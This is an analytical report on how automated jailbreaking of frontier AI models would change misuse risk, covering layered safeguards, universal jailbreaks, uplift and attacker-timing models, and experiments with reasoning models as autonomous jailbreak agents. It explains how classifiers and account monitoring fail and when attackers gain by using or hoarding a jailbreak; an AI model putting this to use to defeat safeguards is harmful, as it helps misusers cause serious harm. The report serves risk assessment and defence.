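# How Fully Automated Jailbreaking of Frontier AI Models Would Change Misuse Risk

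## What a jailbreak is and what full automation would change

Companies that build advanced AI models try to stop them from helping with certain harms, such as making a biological weapon or writing ransomware. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards were meant to block. No developer has managed to rule out jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a way through the safeguards of every system it had tested.

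Breaking the best-defended models has mostly taken skilled people, though, and it is taking them longer. The institute does red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. On one leading model, its expert got help with biological misuse in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. On another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer. Full automation would remove the need for skilled people. An automated attacker is software, often itself an AI model, that finds jailbreaks without a skilled person guiding it. The worry is that a low-skill actor could run one, meaning a would-be misuser with no expertise in jailbreaking and little in the harmful field itself.

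### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find another whenever a step requires a behaviour it doesn't unblock. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can keep reusing it, and so can people who had no part in finding it.

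Testers use somewhat different criteria to judge jailbreaks. The research group FAR.AI, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute also checks whether the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This is a separate test, since a model can comply and still answer badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a milder category in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), made up of jailbreaks that only work on requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks out of caution. It put every jailbreak then reported for its model Claude Fable 5 in that category.

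People can disagree about whether a prompt is a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A strange prompt may get a strange reply from the model while the systems around it still block anything dangerous, so whether the prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on all the defences together.

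### A harmful request's path through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. If someone opens an account and asks for working ransomware, a well-defended service puts roughly five obstacles in their way, though the details differ between companies.

Access rules come first and determine who may use which model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Our ransomware author, who has a new account and no credentials, can only use Fable 5.

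An input classifier then checks the request. Safety classifiers like this one are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. Because classifiers can miss harmful content and block harmless content, Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block many harmless requests, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

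A request that slips past the classifier reaches the model, which may still decline it because of refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. This layer can fail without anyone noticing. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model with different safeguards on and off. An early variant without its biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every time, so an ordinary customer would have seen nothing wrong. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

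Next, an output classifier checks the model's answer. It can block a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent, so an attacker has to get both the question and a useful answer past the safeguards.

The last obstacle, account monitoring, comes after the model answers. It means watching what an account or group of accounts does over time, and banning or reporting misusers. One form, batch-level monitoring, analyses many requests together rather than one at a time. Monitoring is a much bigger obstacle to someone searching for a jailbreak than to someone using a finished one, because the search produces many blocked requests, while a working jailbreak produces few or none.

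Developers call the use of several defences together "defence in depth" or "layered safeguards". An attacker must get past every layer, so no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The layers mostly make attacks take more time and effort, so automation that reduces either would directly weaken them.

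### Skill at jailbreaking and skill in the harmful field

A would-be misuser may lack two skills: getting a model to cooperate, and knowing enough biology, chemistry or hacking to ask for the right things, tell a good answer from a wrong one and carry out the instructions. Anthropic's proposed draft scale for grading jailbreaks rates the two separately, and Anthropic notes that a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, one jailbreak may be easy for anybody to copy but unlock nothing an expert would want, and another may unlock expert-level hacking but need a specialist to operate it.

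Skill at jailbreaking is scarce even among people who practise it. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which volunteers try to break models for prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 of them achieved a break. Those who succeeded produced 157,308 breaks, more than 130 each on average, so a minority seems able to break models repeatedly.

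Automation directly supplies the skill needed to jailbreak a model, but it supplies expertise in the field of misuse only through what the jailbroken model can do. For some time that expertise was limited, because many jailbreaks made the model less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss on three Claude models with strong classifiers. Some techniques that evaded the classifiers reduced the model's capability by about a third and another reduced it by 10–14%, but one automated method evaded them with little loss. A low-skill actor with such a jailbreak can use nearly all of the model's capability.

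The value of that depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this result concerns writing a protocol and leaves open whether non-experts could produce the virus. A jailbreak also scores lower on Anthropic's draft scale if the model produces many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker must still check them using the expert judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

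### Three degrees of automation

"Automated jailbreaking" covers tools of very different power. The simplest try known jailbreaks one after another until one works. Stronger tools find new jailbreaks against a given model without anyone telling them what to try. The strongest would also find another way in, without an expert's help, after the developer retrains a classifier or bans the accounts.

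Replaying known attacks can work because small success rates add up when software makes the attempts. Gray Swan tests models with attacks drawn from its competitions. For biological misuse, it reports a 2.9% chance of a break per attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second. These figures only give a sense of scale, because real attempts are not independent and a break may be a single bad answer rather than a universal jailbreak.

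The gap between models is much wider for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tried known techniques on four leading models in mid-2026 and found numerous universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Human skill still mattered a good deal, since an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models as a random search did. Attackers can choose which model to target, a point FAR.AI makes in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model".

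The clearest case of software finding new jailbreaks against strong defences dates from February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The software found them automatically for a few hundred dollars each. More than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had earlier produced one full success against Anthropic's classifiers. But the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The software attacked only the classifiers, and a person found the basic jailbreak that got past the model's trained refusals. The work also ran on accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

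In late 2026, replay tools are a real threat to weakly defended hosted models and a much smaller threat to the best defended ones. Experts using tools that find new jailbreaks have beaten some of the best classifiers under favourable conditions. No one has yet clearly demonstrated in public a tool that keeps working after patches on a hosted model whose developer bans accounts as usual. The institute's method comes closest because it is a general search procedure, so patching any one jailbreak does not stop it. Both companies have since built defences aimed at it.

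None of these degrees indicates who can operate the tool. Experts may need months to build an automated attacker, but they only have to build it once, and a leaked or rented copy would let a low-skill actor benefit from their work. The institute withheld its code and some details of the method for this reason.

### Whose position changes most

CSIS describes misuse as a threshold that actors need enough capability to reach. Each actor starts with some expertise, money, materials or staff, and AI supplies part of what is missing. Automated jailbreaking would supply the ability to get past a model's safeguards, which some actors already have.

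States gain the least from a tool that anybody can use, because they already employ hackers and scientists and can pay people to build their own automated attacker. They do still use hosted models. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups seeking help with potentially dangerous biology. People like these already have skill in the field.

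Criminal groups are somewhere in the middle. A ransomware gang has money and some hacking ability, and it could already hire someone to jailbreak models. Cheap automation would let it do this routinely instead of occasionally, so the gain is mostly in scale. Curious users, who jailbreak models to see whether they can, would produce many more jailbreaks but little direct harm. They matter mainly because anyone else can use the jailbreaks they post online.

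Automated jailbreaking would change the most for lone attackers, who have nobody to hire to do it for them, but the size of the change depends on the field. Hacking happens entirely online, and CSIS notes that models can now do much of an operation by themselves, so even an unskilled person would gain a lot. In biology, an unskilled person with a perfect jailbreak still has no laboratory, materials or hands-on experience. A trained biologist acting alone has the field skill and perhaps laboratory access, and may mainly lack skill at jailbreaking. That person probably gains more from automation than the complete novice who figures in most discussions.

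### Open-weight models

All of this concerns hosted models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model outside its developer's control. Of the five obstacles, only the trained refusal is part of the download. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply, that users can disable any accompanying classifier, and that developers cannot patch copies they no longer host. For *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services but ran open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers, because a motivated misuser would do the same.

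Automated jailbreaking matters mainly for hosted models, to the extent that they can do things open-weight models cannot, because users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. In December 2025 the institute, citing outside data, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. Strong safeguards on hosted models therefore create a delay, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it widely. Effective automated jailbreaking would shorten that buffer, in the worst case to nothing, because misusers could use a new capability on the day of release instead of waiting for an open model to match it.

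Capability removal means keeping dangerous knowledge or skills out of a model, by filtering its training data or through later training, so that a jailbreak has less to unlock. The institute saw early evidence that filtering can work while sparing harmless abilities, but it was unsure how precise or effective the technique would be in practice.

Even if an excellent automated tool removed the need for skill in jailbreaking a frontier model, an attacker would still need accounts that stay open while the tool searches for a jailbreak. To do harm with the jailbroken model, they would also need it to have the dangerous knowledge and, for anything other than hacking, they would need materials and a place to work.

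## Models of what safeguards are worth when jailbreaking becomes cheap

Safeguards on a hosted AI model mostly slow attackers down. Someone who has to spend weeks looking for a jailbreak may give up or decide to work without AI. Two simple mathematical models quantify this effect. One converts the hours that jailbreaking takes into expected harm per year, which gives an estimate of how much protection is lost when those hours fall. The other concerns an attacker who already has a jailbreak and must choose between using it now and saving it for a more capable AI model. Nobody knows the inputs to either mathematical model well, so both are more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for forecasting.

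### From red-team hours to expected harm

The first model, called an uplift model, comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. This one is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant would give real help with large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards use up enough of a misuser's time. The assumed misuser is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

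The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and keep it secret from the team building the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates to estimate how much time attackers would need for any number of requests.

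Account bans would spoil this measurement, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty is based on how a second red team fares at getting around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that testers can't try.

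The test's patching schedule needs a similar correction. A real novice may get only a few useful answers from a jailbreak before the next daily update removes it, while a red-teamer could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

The uplift model combines these results with experts' estimates of several other quantities:

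- a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one.
- f(t) describes how long people persist, as a probability distribution over hours.
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t hours succeeds without the assistant, and p_pre(t) is the chance with an unrestricted assistant.

Expected annual harm without the assistant is then

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

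The integral takes the chance of success at each length of effort, weights it by the share of people who put in that much effort, and adds up the results. (The paper prints p_pre in this formula, evidently by mistake, since its definitions call for p_none.) Harm with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

To find p_post, Clymer and colleagues delay the unrestricted curve by the time that jailbreaking takes. A novice who makes Q requests an hour with an unrestricted assistant needs r/Q hours for r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra E(r) hours of jailbreaking, so

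p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The uplift is R_post − R_none, the harm the safeguarded assistant adds to what would have happened anyway.

Automation mainly affects E(r). With narrow jailbreaks, E(r) keeps rising, while with a universal jailbreak it jumps once and then stays nearly flat until the developer patches the jailbreak. A good automated attacker would keep E(r) low in both cases, even after patches.

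As an example, the paper simulates a collapse of safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. From then on everyone progresses at the unrestricted rate, including people already partway through. With the paper's parameters, annual risk passes the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so in this example it acts in time.

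That margin exists because the simulated attempts are slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when harm can follow within days. Hacking may often meet one of these conditions. Automation also limits what a developer can achieve in its month. Patching a jailbreak restores the old protection only if attackers need a long time to find another. If they can find one in an hour, the developer's remaining option is to restrict access.

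### An illustrative case with 1,000 attempts

The numbers in this case are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task, and the share who persist for at least t hours is exp(−t/100). People then give up after 100 hours on average, and about one in twenty persists for at least 300 hours. The task takes 300 hours without AI and 100 hours with an unrestricted assistant. Everyone who puts in the required hours succeeds, so the integral in the formulas reduces to the share of people who persist that long.

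| Situation | Hours needed | People who finish | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 | 50 | – |
| Unrestricted assistant | 100 | 368 | 318 |
| Safeguards that take 150 hours to get past | 250 | 82 | 32 |
| Automated jailbreaking that takes 1 hour | 101 | 364 | 314 |
| Automated jailbreaking, with monitoring that stops 80% of users | 101 or 300 | 113 | 63 |

Safeguards that take attackers 150 hours to bypass prevent about 90% of the harm that the unrestricted assistant would add, because most people give up first. If automation cuts the 150 hours to one, almost all of the added harm returns.

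Partial automation also does a lot of damage. If a tool cuts jailbreaking from 150 hours to 50, the number of people who finish rises to about 223, half as large an increase as the one-hour tool produces. Cutting the time from one hour to zero adds only four people. Once jailbreaking is quick, the other 100 hours of work limit attackers, and speeding up jailbreaking further hardly matters.

When jailbreaking takes 200 hours, the assistant no longer saves any time. Beyond that point, the formulas can give a negative uplift because they assume novices keep using the assistant however slow it gets. Real attackers would presumably stop using it, so the uplift should not fall below zero.

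In the last row of the table, account monitoring stops 80% of the attackers from using the assistant, and they continue without it. Of the 200 who keep access, 73 finish, as do 40 of the other 800. Monitoring is therefore valuable, but the assistant still adds twice as much harm as it did when jailbreaking was slow. Monitoring would have to stop about 90% of attackers to bring the added harm back to that earlier level.

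It would also have to stop them early. The figure of 113 assumes that people who lose access have gained nothing from the assistant. Suppose instead that they lose access halfway through, after an hour of jailbreaking and 50 hours of assisted work. They then have 150 hours of unaided work left instead of 300, and about 180 of the original 1,000 people finish. Cheap replacement accounts would raise that number further.

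### Testing the uplift model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of caution. The most important assumption in the worked case is how long people persist. If the average were 50 hours instead of 100, the assistant with slow jailbreaking would add only about 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. At 200 hours, it would add about 63. This fourfold difference in persistence produces a fifteenfold difference in added successes because slow jailbreaking leaves only the most persistent attackers, and small changes in the average greatly change their number. With one-hour jailbreaking, the same two averages give about 130 and 380, only a threefold difference. Automation therefore raises the estimated risk but makes the estimate less sensitive to persistence, which experts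 can only guess at.

The formulas also treat attempts as independent. Even if every red-teamer needs 150 hours, attackers won't all need that long once somebody shares a universal jailbreak. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a jailbreak or an automated tool becomes public and makes safeguards worthless for the whole year. In the worked case, 82 people would then finish in nine years out of ten and 368 in the tenth, for an expected number of about 111 a year. A developer whose threshold is an average could meet it and still face an occasional disastrous year.

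Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by having red-teamers keep working after release and search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a misuser might. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. Buying jailbreaks makes sense while they are scarce, but if a seller had a tool that makes new ones on demand, the developer would need to obtain the tool.

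They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but that number would probably rise if jailbreaking became easy. If twice as many people tried and nothing else changed, twice as many would finish. The increase in attempts could matter as much as the hours saved, and testing the safeguards can't measure it.

It is less clear how well red-teamers represent real attackers. The safety case requires red-teamers to be more skilled than the average novice. The developer hires specialists, pays bonuses for successful attacks, drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and ensures that no red-teamer owns shares in the company. There is some evidence that real attackers are not very skilled. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in specialised jailbreaking communities,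 and did not become more or less complex over time.

Automation undermines this comparison because a novice with a good tool could beat a specialist without one. The comparison is valid only if red-teamers have every tool that novices can get. The safety case's rules allow for this when a tool is public or for sale, but red-teamers can't test with a tool that its owner keeps private.

Finally, in the uplift model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, but attackers face other constraints and have other options. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that making software flaws cheaper to find does not directly and linearly increase what attackers can do. It cites Verizon figures in which attackers exploited software flaws in 20% of breaches, misused login credentials in 22% and used phishing in 16%. A criminal who can buy a stolen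 password may have little use for a jailbroken AI model. In biology, where hands-on skill also matters, trials with novices are a better guide to uplift than time alone.

### When to use a jailbreak and when to save it

Red-team results could also mislead because the best attackers may be holding back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a short mathematical model, looks at an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak. If the attacker uses it now, the developer may notice and patch it. If the attacker waits, somebody else may discover it first, but AI models will be more capable by then, so misusing them will be worth more.

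Let h be the jailbreak's half-life in months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Let t now be the time in which AI capabilities double, also in months. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value: a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Relative to using it today, the expected value of waiting d months is

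U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it is worth if it does. Waiting another month pays as long as the proportional gain, 1/(t + d), exceeds the proportional risk of loss, (ln 2)/h. The best delay is where the two are equal:

d = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if this is negative

With a constant half-life, h/ln 2 is also the average lifetime of a jailbreak. The attacker should therefore wait one doubling time less than the average lifetime.

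The essay uses 4.3 months for t, based on a finding by the research organisation METR (2026) that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

| Half-life (months) | Best delay (months) | Chance it still works | Expected value, relative to immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 0 | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 1.9 |
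| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 3.4 |

With a half-life of a year, the attacker waits about 13 months and accepts a slightly less than even chance that the jailbreak will survive, because it will be worth four times as much if it does. Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first six months, which already give an expected value of 1.7, so an attacker with any reason to hurry loses little by using the jailbreak then. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

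The best delay changes little with the doubling time. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, which would shorten the 13-month wait to about 12. Progress may also have sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the doubling time fell by half, to about 2.1 months, the best delay would be about 15 months. This would have a larger effect on the expected value of waiting, which would rise from 1.9 to 3.4, and on the half-life below which waiting is pointless, which would fall from three months to one and a half.

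The assumption of linear growth in value matters much more. If value doubled with every doubling of capability, the attacker should wait indefinitely whenever the half-life was longer than the doubling time, and never wait when it was shorter. If value had already levelled off because today's AI models are good enough for the attacker's crime, the attacker would have no reason to wait. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than linear. Value probably grows quite differently for a ransomware gang than for a group seeking help with a biological weapon, which may find AI models nearly useless until one passes some threshold.

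A constant half-life also ignores the effect of new model releases. An attacker saves a jailbreak because it might be more valuable on a future model, but new models often come with new safeguards, so the jailbreak is unusually likely to stop working when one is released. Losses would therefore come in steps, with each release, rather than at a steady rate. An attacker whose jailbreak depends on the quirks of one model should not save it, even if the developer is slow to patch.

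The essay does include failure to transfer between models in its half-life, along with patching and discovery by other people. It also assumes that developers improve their safeguards after discovering attacks, and notes that some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Half-lives therefore probably differ a lot between developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team said that effort and investment, rather than smarter models, had driven recent improvements in safeguards.

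### The comparison with stockpiled software exploits

There is little public data on how long unused jailbreaks last, but zero-day exploits are similar, and governments and others have stockpiled them for years. A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Analysts have both models and data on when using one is worthwhile.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, distinguish two properties of an exploit. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it unused. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it now. They assume that the stakes vary from year to year, so the owner picks a threshold and uses the exploit only when the stakes reach it. The exploit's value, V, is then

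V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts future gains.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which a die roll sets the stakes, the discount factor is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. An exploit with a 10% chance of lasting the year if unused is worth using on any roll. If it is certain to last, its owner should wait for a four or higher. High stealth favors earlier use, because an owner who can use an exploit repeatedly has little reason to save it. When the stakes are constant, as they suggest is the case for someone exploiting stolen credit card data, the best policy is to start immediately and continue as long as possible.

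The jailbreak essay leaves out stealth, a jailbreak's ability to survive use, and so in effect assumes each jailbreak is used once. This probably overstates the value of hoarding to an ordinary criminal, who can profit from a jailbreak now and still have it when the next AI model comes out if it survives months of careful use. Stealth depends heavily on account monitoring. Better monitoring lowers it, which protects today's AI model but gives patient attackers more reason to save their jailbreaks for a later one.

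Data on software exploits suggest very long lifetimes. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days from a private research group. The zero-days had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the risk that somebody else would discover one within a year was 5.7%. The article cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. At that average lifetime, the formula for jailbreaks gives a wait of about six and a half years. Nobody can sensibly plan that far ahead in AI, so the formula is only useful for much shorter lifetimes.

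The RAND data offer a rough check on the assumption of a constant half-life. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). A constant half-life with the same average would put those points at about 2.0 and 9.6 years. The fit is fairly good, though somewhat more flaws ended early than a constant half-life predicts.

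People in the exploit trade have disputed the average lifetime. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, which supplies exploits, said they typically last about a year, with a range of one month to three years. If jailbreaks lasted a year on average, the formula would give a wait of just under eight months. Herr and Ablon (2017) warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the choice of time interval can also significantly change estimates of rediscovery. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin proposed an alternative to Axelrod and Iliev's model, partly because their model has fewer quantities that are hard to measure.

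Jailbreaks of hosted models should generally stop working sooner than software exploits. A software maker usually can't see attackers using an exploit on other people's computers, while every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. Software exploits can also stay useful long after they are discovered, because patches take time to arrive and many users are slow to install them. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month. When an AI developer updates a classifier, the update can protect every user at once.

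### Whether automation makes hoarding pointless

Automation would probably shorten the half-lives of jailbreaks, because developers and independent testers can run automated attackers too. Axelrod and Iliev similarly argue that more effort to discover exploits makes each one more likely to be rediscovered, so owners use them sooner and prices fall. If more searching made discovery and patching four times as fast, the half-life would drop from 12 months to three, and the best delay in the timing formula would fall from 13 months to almost zero.

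This requires defenders to find the same jailbreaks that attackers have saved. The closest evidence from software is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese technology companies that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

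Mosk shows that the share in the second result fell because the companies were disclosing many more flaws that nobody had been using, so the fall need not mean that attackers' stockpile is shrinking. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to large non-Chinese companies, and neither did the number of zero-days. It may be too early to tell, since before the project began attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months. The companies also average only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Automated discovery has clearly helped defenders find more flaws, but it has not yet been shown to find the ones attackers already have.

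Automation could also end hoarding by making jailbreaks easy to replace. The essay treats a jailbreak as scarce, which makes sense when finding one takes skilled people a long time. An attacker with a good automated tool could use a jailbreak now and find another when a better AI model arrives.

Using the jailbreak immediately can be the better plan even if the tool doesn't reliably produce replacements. In the case with a 12-month half-life, saving the jailbreak for 13 months has an expected value of 1.9. Using it immediately is worth 1, and a working replacement 13 months later would be worth about 4. If a replacement costs almost nothing to make, the attacker does better by using the jailbreak now as long as the tool has more than about a 22% chance of producing one that works.

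Shorter half-lives and cheap replacements both lead attackers to use jailbreaks sooner, but they do not help defenders equally. If half-lives fall because developers find and fix jailbreaks quickly, attackers have fewer working jailbreaks. If attackers stop hoarding because they can always make more, defenders see more accurately what attackers can do, but they also face more attacks and gain less from each patch. Which effect is larger depends on whether developers can retrain their safeguards faster than jailbreaking tools adapt, and on how expensive bans make the search for new jailbreaks.

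Even then, some attackers would have reason to hold back. A state agency might have a jailbreak that common tools don't find, and its half-life could stay long while those of ordinary jailbreaks collapsed. Or the agency might have a private automated attacker and want to save the tool itself, because the developer could learn from blocked requests how it works and build a defence against it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such a tool has high persistence and low stealth, so its owner should wait for a high-stakes occasion to use it.

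## Experiments with automated attackers on refusal training

Refusal training slows human attackers, who must think of something else to try after each refusal, but software can try again immediately, as often as its owner likes. Experiments since 2025 have measured how well trained refusals withstand such repeated attempts, and the results vary greatly between models.

### Repeating an unchanged request

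Retrying can work even without a jailbreak. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it later. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, old open-weight model. When asked directly in the main experiment, it helped with none of them. They then collected 100 replies to each request without changing the wording, and an AI judge counted half of the requests as successes. Nguyen and colleagues think this suggests that refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible.

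Half is probably too high. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and picking the best of 100 gives a useless reply many chances to pass as a success. The choice of judge mattered even more in the main experiment. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time when it looked for a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read 50 replies from one model to these attacks and found that 31 merely restated the request.

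### Reasoning models as attackers

A more capable attacker changes its approach after each refusal. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models in this role. Before each reply, these models plan in notes that the target can't see. For each conversation, an attacker received general instructions and one harmful request, then talked with a target model for ten turns without further human help. The experiment used nine targets and 70 requests, ten in each of seven domains: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. Three AI judges scored each of the target's replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

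The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. With ten replies per conversation, each request had 360 chances. Most individual replies fell well short, and even in cybercrime, the domain with the most successes, only 7.89% got the top score. The 97% figure describes an attacker who can use every attacking model, will accept an answer from any target and needs only one top-scoring reply.

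Results for individual targets are more informative about refusal training. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of the 70 requests, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 63. OpenAI's o4-mini gave top-scoring answers to 24, and its more widely used GPT-4o to 43. The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 63 requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only nine.

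As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put the same 70 requests to the targets directly, and no target gave top-scoring answers to more than three. The researchers attribute the difference from the main experiment to the attackers' conversations. They are probably mostly right, but each target had 40 chances to give a top-scoring answer to each request in the main experiment and only one in the control. A fairer control would have asked each question directly 40 times.

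The control also suggests that direct requests are a poor test of resistance. On these requests, Claude 4 Sonnet's average harm score was 0.46 and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.52. A developer who tested only direct requests would have rated them about equal, even though Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target under attack and DeepSeek-V3 was the least.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that their method makes jailbreaking accessible to people without technical expertise. Using it may take little skill, but the researchers first refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing. They checked only some of the answers for accuracy, and a novice might not notice that an answer was wrong. The target models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

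### Models that refuse every direct request

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official interface, so any filters that DeepSeek runs there would also have been in place.

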